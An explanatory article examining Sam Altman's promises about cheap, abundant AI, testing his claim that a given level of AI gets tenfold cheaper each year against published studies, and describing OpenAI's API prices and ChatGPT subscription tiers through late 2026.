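# Sam Altman and OpenAI on cheap AI for everyone and premium-priced tiers

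## What Altman has promised about the price of AI

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. He ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019 and co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab in 2015, according to the speaker's biography in Webex's *Frontier Models & AI*. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, counted more than a billion weekly users and 2.5 million businesses.

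Since early 2025 Altman has argued in essays, talks and posts that AI is getting cheaper very fast and that everyone on Earth should have plenty of it. OpenAI sells ChatGPT plans at $200 and $500 a month alongside its free one. Whether those prices conflict with his position depends a good deal on exactly what he promised, which is narrower than the slogans suggest.

### Tokens, prices and compute

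AI models read and write text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of one. Developers who build products on OpenAI's models through its API, the connection that lets one program use another, pay one rate per million tokens of input (the text they send) and a higher rate per million tokens of output (the text the model writes). Chang (2026), in *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*, gave the July 2026 API price of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, as $5 for input and $30 for output, or $5/$30 for short. At that price, a developer who sends 10,000 tokens of documents and gets back a 2,000-token answer pays 5 cents for the input and 6 cents for the output.

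The price of AI depends on the cost of computing power, or compute, which companies use for training and inference. Altman explained both to investors in March 2026, in a talk transcribed as Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. Training is like the 22 years a person spends on an education: a huge number of chips work through data for weeks or months to produce a file of numbers. Inference is the work the finished model does to answer a question, such as one about physics. A company trains a model once but pays for inference every time someone uses it. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more compute, and an agent, an AI system that carries out a task of many steps by itself, uses far more again.

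### The three claims of February 2025

Altman set out his view of the economics of AI in *Three Observations*, a short essay published on his blog on 9 February 2025. The first observation is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data and inference compute. This means that if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times and three take a thousand. Altman bases this on "scaling laws", measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources behind it, and adds that one can apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting predictable gains.

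Altman then claims that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted this claim the same day. Altman compares the rate with Moore's law, the rule of thumb for computer chips, which he puts at a doubling every 18 months. Tenfold a year comes to more than thirtyfold over the same 18 months. As evidence, he says the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is much steeper than the fifteenfold to thirtyfold drop his own rule would give over that period.

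Altman's last observation is that the social and economic value of intelligence grows "super-exponentially" as intelligence rises linearly. He needs this to justify the spending, because if each equal step up in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before, investors will keep paying only if each step is worth more than ten times as much as the last. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He gives no figures for this observation, which is by far the least supported of the three.

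Altman's price claim is about "a given level" of performance, meaning what it costs to reach the same standard a year later with whichever model does it most cheaply. He makes no claim about the price of the frontier model, the most capable one on sale at the time. Suppose each level is the gain from ten times the resources, so that it costs ten times as much as the level below, and the price of every level falls by 90% each year. A customer who stays at the same level pays $100 in the first year, $10 in the second and $1 in the third. One who moves up a level every year pays $100 each time. One who moves up two levels a year pays $100, then $1,000, then $10,000. This example is simplified, since Altman gives no units for intelligence and sellers don't charge strictly by cost, but all three outcomes are consistent with his essay.

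### What the essay concedes

Altman doesn't claim that cheap AI will make people more equal. He writes in *Three Observations* that technological progress tends to improve health and prosperity on average and over the long run, but that increasing equality "does not seem technologically determined" and may require new ideas. He worries in particular about the balance of power between capital and labor, which could "easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. The reasoning is that workers have bargaining power because owners need them, and they lose some of it if owners can buy the same work from a data center. He also expects the prices of many goods to fall dramatically, while those of luxury goods and land may rise even more dramatically.

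Altman names two possible remedies. One is a "compute budget", an allotment of AI computing power that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He says he is open to this idea, which he calls strange-sounding, but doesn't say how large the allotment would be, who would pay for it or whether people could sell theirs. The other is "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible", which he thinks could in many ways have the desired effect without an allotment.

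A compute budget would give people a share regardless of income, whereas falling prices let everyone buy more but don't change how much each person can buy relative to others. If the price drops tenfold, someone with $10 to spend gets ten times as much AI as before, and so does someone with $10,000. Lower prices therefore help a lot if the concern is that people will go without AI. They help much less if the concern is bargaining power, which depends on how much one side has compared with the other.

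Altman's goal is for anyone in 2035 to be able to command intellectual capacity equal to that of everyone alive in 2025.

### "Too cheap to meter"

Four months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) went further and argued that the cost of intelligence should eventually come close to the cost of electricity. He reasoned that robots would build more robots, which would build chip factories and data centers, making the equipment steadily cheaper until electricity was the main remaining expense. He put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would cover roughly 29,000 such queries. His figure is for chat, however, and doesn't describe the load from an agent that works all day.

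The essay also makes wide access to the most powerful systems conditional on safety. Altman suggests that the best path "might be something like" first solving the alignment problem, which means robustly guaranteeing that AI systems learn and act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The next step would be to make superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He doesn't say who would judge whether the alignment problem had been solved.

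Near the end he writes that intelligence too cheap to meter is "well within grasp". The technology site Noqta (2026) traces the phrase to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who predicted in 1954 that homes would have electricity too cheap to meter. Taken literally, the phrase means power so cheap that measuring each household's use would not be worth the trouble. Nuclear power spread, but utilities still meter household electricity.

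Altman grew more confident over the summer. *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he told a banking conference at the Federal Reserve on 22 July 2025 that OpenAI looked "about to deliver" on the phrase. He said the cost of each unit of intelligence had fallen by more than a factor of ten every year for five years, which compounds to more than 100,000-fold. He didn't define the unit. He gave the example of a coding task that once took an expert days and that AI now finished in five minutes for less than a dollar. He also made an argument for cheap AI unrelated to the frontier, saying that in much of the developing world the alternative to a ChatGPT doctor is no doctor.

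In September 2025, Altman made two statements that are in tension. One was a blog post, *Abundant Intelligence*, in which he wrote that people may eventually come to see access to AI as a fundamental human right. He speculated that with 10 gigawatts of computing capacity, AI might find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth, but that a world short of compute would have to choose between them. To avoid that choice, he proposed building more capacity, with the aim of a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week.

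The other was a post on X, quoted in BGR's *Sam Altman Teases Mysterious But Expensive ChatGPT Features Coming Soon*, announcing products that use a lot of compute. Some features would "initially" go only to subscribers of Pro, OpenAI's $200 plan, and some new products would carry extra fees. Altman added that OpenAI still intended to drive the cost of intelligence down "as aggressively as we can", but also wanted to learn what a lot of compute could do at current costs. This is at least consistent with the February essay, with new abilities starting out expensive and reaching everyone else later, when that level of ability has become cheap. He did not say how long "initially" would last.

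### Intelligence on a meter

Futurism's *Big Spenders* reports that Altman told a town hall for software builders in January 2026 that abundance and much lower costs "should be an equalizing force in society", provided that governments and companies don't botch the policy around it, which he said could happen. He also liked the idea of letting people who pay for the Pro model spend their token budget on other companies' services, according to a forum thread titled *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*. That would benefit only paying customers, so it falls well short of a compute budget for everyone on Earth.

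Altman gave his fullest account of how he expects the business to work in his BlackRock talk of 11 March 2026. His interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, sits on OpenAI's board, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* pointed out. Altman repeated that he wanted intelligence too cheap to meter, and admitted that the old phrase "didn't quite work" for energy. Less than two minutes later he said OpenAI would sell intelligence much as utilities sell power and water, and customers would "buy it from us on a meter". By then "too cheap to meter" had probably become shorthand for "very cheap" but still billed, though taken literally the two statements contradict each other. In the Rev transcript, he also expects some customers to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and someday billions, on a single valuable problem.

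Altman also said he cares so much about supply because, if there isn't enough compute, either OpenAI can't sell it or the price gets very high and it "kind of goes to rich people". Otherwise society has to decide centrally which uses deserve it, and he thinks such decisions almost always go badly. His answer was to flood the market. He said that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, over about 16 months, though he wasn't sure of the timeline. This figure is again the price of a fixed level of capability.

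Altman offered no new way to address the balance between capital and labor. *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying at the same event that the balance changes if people can't outwork a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI, and that he doesn't think "anyone knows what to do". Thirteen months earlier, Altman had written that early intervention might be necessary.

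Altman broadened the promise in June 2026. In *Built for broad benefit*, he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI should be available to everyone "as much as they need" and set the goal of a personal AGI for every person on Earth (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can handle complex problems at human level in many fields. Altman and Pachocki gave no price or date.

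Customers were complaining about cost in the same weeks, and Altman conceded that it had become "a huge issue" for them (Morales, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*). People were using vastly more tokens, though the price per token hadn't shot up. The monthly usage of OpenAI's top user had grown a millionfold in a little over six years, from about 100,000 tokens to about 100 billion, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

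Altman expects this to continue. In a talk at Stanford, covered in Chinese by 李 in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*, he compared AI to energy, saying that people use more of it when it becomes ten times cheaper. Demand may therefore keep growing faster than the supply of new hardware, and in some sense the shortage of compute will last as long as AI keeps improving. This is hard to reconcile with what he said in March. If AI goes to the rich because it is scarce, and it stays scarce, then flooding the market may never quite work. Everyone could still get more AI each year, so the shortage doesn't rule out the promise of cheap AI, but it weakens the hope that low prices alone will settle who gets the most.

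In July Altman said that GPT-5.6 Sol was half the price of Anthropic's rival model, Claude Fable 5, and that OpenAI would be "happy to deliver at one-quarter", as Chang reported. Fable cost $10/$50, so Sol's input price was exactly half and its output price slightly more than half. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 percent to $0.20/$1.20. Announcing the cut in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar argued that customers should judge by the cost of a successful outcome, including retries and human oversight, rather than by the price of a token. She has a point, since repeated failures can make a model with low token prices expensive to use. But her measure also makes the promise harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI publishes its token prices and nobody publishes the cost of an outcome.

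Altman's most recent long statement on the subject is an interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published on 29 October as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). A Chinese version, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), covers the passages on money. OpenAI had planned to charge a single price per task for its next generation of models instead of billing by the token. Customers objected strongly. They preferred per-token billing, even where it might cost them more, to a price whose calculation they couldn't see.

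In the same conversation he said that the gap between how ordinary people and the most advanced users use AI is widening. A few years ago it was hard to usefully spend more than a dollar of compute on one question; now a user can set thousands of teams of agents on a problem. When one company can put $10,000 of compute into a contest and its rival $100,000, he said, the result is obvious, and how society should think about dividing up compute is a big question. He did not bring up the compute budget as an answer, but he did offer a bet on price. OpenAI had spent about $10 million of compute on its proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and he bet that a year later it could produce the same proof for a hundredth of that. In his February 2025 essay he had claimed a tenfold fall in price over twelve months, not a hundredfold one.

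## How fast a given level of AI gets cheaper

Anyone can check Altman's tenfold claim, because AI companies publish their token prices and independent testers publish the models' scores. The claim holds up fairly well, but his example of it doesn't.

### The 150-fold example

Altman's evidence was a 150-fold fall in the price per token between GPT-4, in early 2023, and GPT-4o. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a 2024 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 at $5 for input and $15 for output, which made input 6 times cheaper than GPT-4's and output 4 times cheaper. By August it had cut those prices to $2.50 and $10, or 12 and 6 times cheaper than GPT-4's.

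Analysts often compare models by a single price, a weighted average that assumes three input tokens for every output token. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI used this average in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). In their data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, while GPT-4o cost $7.50 at launch and $4.38 after its price cut. By this measure, GPT-4o was at most nine times cheaper than GPT-4.

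Only GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024, comes close to Altman's figure. It was priced at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which made its input 200 times cheaper than GPT-4's, its output 100 times cheaper and its average price about 143 times cheaper. Altman probably had this model in mind.

The price drop to GPT-4o was about fourfold a year at launch and a little under fivefold a year after the price cut, while the drop to GPT-4o mini was about fortyfold a year. All three rates are much faster than Moore's law, which comes to about 1.6-fold a year, but the two for GPT-4o are well below tenfold.

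However, Altman's claim is about a level of performance, and GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4 on some tests. In Epoch's data, it scored 48 percent on a set of hard math problems, against GPT-4's 23, and people preferred its answers in side-by-side comparisons. But it fell short of GPT-4's 86 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The cheapest model to match that score by mid-2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19, 17 times cheaper than GPT-4. GPT-4's level of performance therefore became either 17 or 143 times cheaper in little more than a year, depending on the task.

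### Pricing a fixed level

Cottier and colleagues take a score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. They go through the models in order of release and pick out each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model did. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, and the slope gives the yearly rate at which the price falls.

The cheapest model that could match GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, $15 in November and $6 in late February 2024. The price fell to 50 cents a week later and to 13 cents by May. In December 2024 the cheapest such model, Microsoft's Phi 4, cost 12 cents. The fitted line falls fortyfold a year, though the first and last prices alone give about 27-fold. Most of the drop came within a few months, and the price then hardly moved for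 seven months.

Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked a range of scores on six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, with a median of fiftyfold. The top of that range deserves little weight. The estimate of about 900-fold comes from a line through just four models released over seven months, and nobody has shown that the price of any level fell that much in an actual year. The researchers doubt that the fastest trends, all of which began after January 2024, will last. They also warn that developers may train models on benchmark questions, accidentally or deliberately. If so, a cheap model that matches GPT-4's score may still be worse at real work, and the price of real ability has fallen more slowly than the price of the score.

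Their main figures also leave out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate text before they answer. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by what those tokens cost at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted an equation of the form

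log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

where the logit stretches the scale near its ends, so that going from 90 to 95 percent counts for more than going from 50 to 55. The coefficient c gives the change in price over time for a fixed score. In their main analysis they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a sensible customer would choose among those.

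Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on AIME (competition math) and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified (real software problems). The 90 percent confidence interval for AIME runs from about 5 to 26. For SWE-bench Verified it runs from 0.7 to 32, so prices there may not have fallen at all. They give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch's: they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they leave out the early period when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and they have far more models per benchmark.

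A tenfold fall in price each year therefore looks like a reasonable round number, towards the high end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates and near the bottom of Epoch's. But the rate varies widely between levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, hardly faster than Moore's law. People who need only simple answers have gained much less from recent price cuts than people who need what the best models could do a year ago, though simple answers were already cheap.

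Altman speaks of "cost", while both studies measure prices, which also fall when sellers accept lower profit margins. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. For these models, the price of a given AIME score fell 4.7-fold a year rather than 11.7-fold, which suggests that competition accounts for a good part of the overall price drop in math. After they allowed for hardware costs falling about 30 percent a year, a roughly threefold annual drop remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

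Evidence from 2026 mostly fits this pattern. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years. The price of mid-tier models halved every 1.55 years, which is no faster than Moore's law as Altman states it. These rates are probably so low because they track classes of product, and the models in each class keep improving. Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same result. In an Epoch comparison on university-level math problems, described in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to get about 27 percent right in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 matched that score eight months later with 5 million.

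People find much larger multiples when they compare two hand-picked models. Aigazine reported that o3-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, cost $200 per task to score 75.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 reasoning test, and that GPT-5.1 scored 72.8 percent at 67 cents per task. Altman called the 300-fold improvement in a year "nuts". The newer model scored slightly lower, so this isn't quite the same level of AI. The comparison also uses only one test, and the earlier model was unusually expensive to run on it.

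### The case of GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI's releases in September 2026 show how quickly a given level of AI can get cheaper. Early that month, the company launched GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, at $10/$50. On 22 September it released the mid-sized GPT-6 Sol at $2/$10, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited the cut to more efficient inference and caching, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol at the same price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the new model "nearly matches" Astra in agentic coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the token price.

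Independent tests largely support this. In *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the new Sol one point below Astra on its Intelligence Index, which combines many evaluations. Sol cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. On the firm's coding index, Sol at its second-highest effort setting scored one point above Astra for less than 15 percent of the cost, but at its highest setting it scored two points below.

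In OpenAI's own results, listed in *OpenAI 发布 GPT-6.1 Sol，性能媲美 Astra、费用仅为 1/5* (杨, 2026), Sol and Astra tied on DeepSWE, a software engineering test. Astra led by 2.1 points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, but cost about seven times as much per task as Sol. Astra was also slightly ahead on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026).

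So a customer who waited three weeks could get nearly the same scores for between a fifth and a seventh of the price. Converting this drop into a yearly rate would make little sense, because OpenAI set both prices and Astra's included a premium for being first. How much cheaper Astra's level of AI became also depends partly on how capable Astra was, and it may have been easier to match than its price implied. Willison quoted Artificial Analysis' launch-day finding that Astra only equaled the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index and trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by five points. The firm's figures from the end of September imply that Astra was about six points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, probably because the firm had revised the index in between.

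By late October OpenAI had a still cheaper model at that level, at least on one test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* reported that Terra performed on par with GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, at a tenth of Astra's price per token.

### The price of the best model

The best model does not necessarily get cheaper, however. The table below lists prices for OpenAI's flagship models and for GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 prices come from TestingCatalog, and the latest ones come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). The last column uses the same three-to-one weighting as before.

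| Model | Date of price | Input/output, per million tokens | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30/$60 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5/$15 | $7.50 |
| GPT-4o, after cut | August 2024 | $2.50/$10 | $4.38 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75/$14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $21/$168 | $57.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $5/$30 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10/$50 | $20.00 |
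| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8/$40 | $16.00 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the average price fell by a factor of 2.3 in 44 months, or about 1.3-fold a year, which is slower than Moore's law. All of the fall came before the end of 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra costs more than three times as much per token as GPT-5.2 did a year earlier, and GPT-5.2 Pro cost more than the original GPT-4. The newer models are far more capable, but a customer who always wants OpenAI's best model has seen prices rise since 2024, which is consistent with Altman's essay.

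The gap between the top and bottom of OpenAI's price list has also grown. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost about 19 times as much per token as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the company's cheap model at the time. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sells at $0.10/$0.50 for jobs such as summarizing documents.

### Price per token and cost per task

Customers pay for tokens but want finished tasks, and the number of tokens a task takes varies enormously between models. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model through a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price per token generally fell. Slightly better scores required enough extra inference to outweigh the drop in token prices.

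Astra's launch continued that trend. Its token prices were two and a half times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. MindStudio, which sells AI tools, noted that Astra used only about 10 percent fewer output tokens on general tests, not nearly enough to offset the higher price. According to Artificial Analysis' late-September figures, the cost per task rose from $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol to $3.26 for Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra then reversed it, at least on the tests OpenAI chose to publish. According to company figures relayed by Newsroom America, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam and cost less than a third as much to run. Its token prices were only 20 percent lower, so most of the saving must come from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* points to fewer output tokens. The company also cut the price of cached input, which is text the model has already processed,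 from $1 to 40 cents per million tokens. This helps agents a lot because they reread the same material at every step.

Token prices can understate or overstate how much cheaper one model is than another per task, because models can use different numbers of tokens for the same work. GPT-6.1 Sol's tokens cost a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra's, but its tasks cost about a seventh as much on OSWorld 2.0 and nearly a quarter as much on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work at a computer's command line. OpenAI's Terminal-Bench Science figures, as listed by 杨, are $5.47 per task for Sol and $23.80 for Astra.

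Even cost per task is a fair measure only if the customer gets a usable result, and developers who use the API pay for the tokens whether or not they get one. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that some early testers saw the new models get stuck in unproductive loops or abandon assignments too soon. In one case, days of attempted improvements reportedly left a coding project performing worse. An OpenAI employee replied that some reviewers had probably missed substantial changes made in the last days before launch.

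## What each price tier buys, and why there are tiers

Developers pay OpenAI by the token, but individuals who use ChatGPT pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. Each plan, or tier, has its own models and usage allowance, which is how much a person can use a model before having to wait or pay more. OpenAI has kept its $20 and $200 prices since it introduced them, but it has added plans at other prices and repeatedly changed what the $200 plan includes.

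### From $20 to $500

ChatGPT was free when it came out in November 2022, and OpenAI had no plan for making money from it. Altman later said the company tested two prices, $20 and $42, without doing a proper pricing study, and picked $20 because people thought $42 was a little too much (interview quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions*). The $20 plan, Plus, went on sale in February 2023.

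OpenAI launched Pro in December 2024 at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus. Fortune (2024) reported that subscribers got unlimited access to the company's most powerful models, including an expanded version of o1. This version used more compute on each answer, so Pro customers were paying for better answers as well as more of them.

A month later Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on Pro because "people use it much more than we expected". He added that he had chosen the price himself and had thought it would be profitable. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that Altman was considering charging by usage instead of offering unlimited access for a flat fee.

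OpenAI then added plans between its existing prices. It introduced Go, a cheaper plan than Plus, in India in August 2025, extended it to 170 more countries, and then made it available worldwide, at $8 a month in the US, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*. In April 2026 it added a version of Pro at $100, the same price as Anthropic's Claude Max. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026) reported that the new plan included the same models as the $200 plan and allowed five times as much use as Plus of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

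OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan on 10 September 2026, after what it called unprecedented demand for GPT-6 Astra, and reopened the plan on 30 September with a smaller allowance. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the new allowance came to roughly half the "API spend" of the old one (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back*). This meant subscribers could use about half as much AI as before, valued at the prices developers pay.

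In the October version of its help page *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, OpenAI said the lower allowance was meant "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". This is a reasonable argument for people who used the mid-sized model. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, so half the API spend bought about as many tokens as before. The argument is weakest for Astra, the model that had caused the shortage. Astra hadn't become cheaper, so a subscriber who wanted only Astra got about half as much of it for the same $200.

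As some compensation, OpenAI also promised not to bring back a five-hour usage limit for Pro 200 subscribers. This let them use their weekly allowance whenever they liked, but didn't increase it.

On 29 September, at its DevDay conference, OpenAI announced Pro 500, a $500 plan with a faster mode called Ultrafast. It also said that existing Pro 200 subscribers would lose half their usage a month later (Constantin, 2026, *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*). OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol at the same event, making near-frontier AI much cheaper on the day it introduced its most expensive individual plan.

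The cut for existing subscribers never happened. McNeal (2026) reports in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* that, after complaints, Sottiaux announced on 29 October that OpenAI was doubling the limits on all three Pro plans. According to the late November version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Pro 100 and Pro 500 got twice their previous allowance, but on Pro 200 only the reduced allowance doubled, so existing $200-a-month subscribers ended up with the same amount as before.

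Plus subscribers got nothing extra. If Pro 100 still included five times as much Codex usage as Plus in October, as it had in April, the change raised that to ten times as much, for five times the price. People who could afford $100 a month would then have gotten about twice as much usage per dollar as people who could afford only $20.

### What the plans include now

The table shows the plans for individuals as of late November 2026. The Pro details come from OpenAI's help page, and most of the rest come from a mid-November copy of OpenAI's *Pricing* page. That copy leaves out the dollar amounts, so the Go and Plus prices are those OpenAI gave when it launched Go worldwide. "Work" is ChatGPT Work, an agent that takes on whole projects.

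| Plan | US price per month | Main GPT-6 models | Usage and speed | Ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna | Unlimited text chats; limited uploads, images, Work and Codex | Possible |
| Go | $8 | As Free | More uploads, images and messages with tools; longer memory | Possible |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Work and Codex | Expanded Work and Codex | None |
| Pro 100 | $100 | As Plus, with GPT-6 Pro in chat | More than Plus; always-on agent; no Ultrafast | None |
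| Pro 200 | $200 | As Pro 100 | More than Pro 100; Ultrafast for GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex only | None |
| Pro 500 | $500 | As Pro 100 | Highest allowance; Ultrafast included | None |

"Unlimited" use is subject to rules against abuse. When Go launched worldwide, OpenAI said it planned to show ads on Free and Go but not on Plus or higher tiers, and that the ads would help pay for free access. A later OpenAI help page describes the ads on Go as a test in certain regions.

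The available models differ most between Go and Plus. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported that Plus subscribers could use both new models in Work and Codex from launch day. A $20-a-month Plus subscription therefore includes OpenAI's most capable public model, up to a usage limit. Above $20, customers mostly pay for more usage and faster speeds.

GPT-6 Pro, a setting in ordinary chat that runs on GPT-6 Astra, is a partial exception. Among individual subscribers, only those on Pro plans can use it. Plus subscribers also have Astra, but in Work and Codex, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*.

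Speed is the main attraction of Pro 500. In early November, it was the only Pro plan with Ultrafast, according to OpenAI's help page. OpenAI widened access when it launched GPT-6.2 that month, as Keverenge noted, but Pro 200 subscribers can use Ultrafast only with GPT-6.2 Sol in Codex.

With GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast uses up a subscriber's allowance eight times as fast as standard mode, so a week's allowance would cover only an eighth as much work. Once the allowance runs out, subscribers can buy credits, which Ultrafast uses at six times the standard rate. OpenAI warns that these multiples don't guarantee a matching gain in speed.

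It's hard to work out what any of these plans is worth because OpenAI doesn't publish exact allowances. In late November, OpenAI also changed how it counts usage after finding that it had undercounted some GPT-6.2 requests. Subscribers now reach their limits sooner for the same price, but OpenAI gave no figures in its email about the correction (Gupta, 2026, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*). The new models do use fewer output tokens, which OpenAI says lets people get more done within the same limits, but a subscriber can't easily tell which of these changes matters more.

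### An 80-fold difference in price

OpenAI began bringing GPT-6 to every ChatGPT plan on 8 October, according to *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026). Free users got Luna as their version of GPT-6, which cost developers one-eightieth as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra ($0.10/$0.50 versus $8/$40).

A request with 10,000 tokens of documents and a 2,000-token answer costs 0.2 cents with Luna and 16 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, split evenly between input and output in both cases. The gap was larger in October, when OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 100 times the price of Luna.

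This doesn't mean Astra is 80 times as capable. Prices include profit, and small improvements at the top can cost a lot, as the near tie between GPT-6.1 Sol and the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra showed. Luna's answer to a simple question may be just as useful as Astra's. The difference matters more on long jobs, where an agent has to get many steps right in a row.

Free users also face limits unrelated to the model's quality. On the free plan, ChatGPT's quick-answer mode can handle 27,000 tokens at a time, and the user can fill only part of that, about 12 pages of text. Someone with a 60-page contract would have to split it up. Free users do get limited access to a more expensive model, GPT-5.6 Terra ($2/$12), in Work and Codex on a desktop computer.

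### The $20,000 agent

In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was planning far more expensive products, with agents priced at $2,000 a month for "high-income knowledge workers", $10,000 for software development and $20,000 for PhD-level research. OpenAI had told some investors that agents could eventually bring in 20 to 25 percent of its revenue, according to Slashdot's summary, *OpenAI Plots Charging $20,000 a Month For PhD-Level Agents*.

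OpenAI didn't confirm the prices, and accounts of the report differ on how firm the plans were. According to Slashdot's summary, OpenAI was preparing to launch the agents, while Windows Central's *$20,000/month for OpenAI’s specialized AI agents with "PhD-level" intelligence* describes discussions about what the company could charge. None of OpenAI's listed plans for individuals costs close to $2,000. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever sold an agent at one of the reported prices under a private contract.

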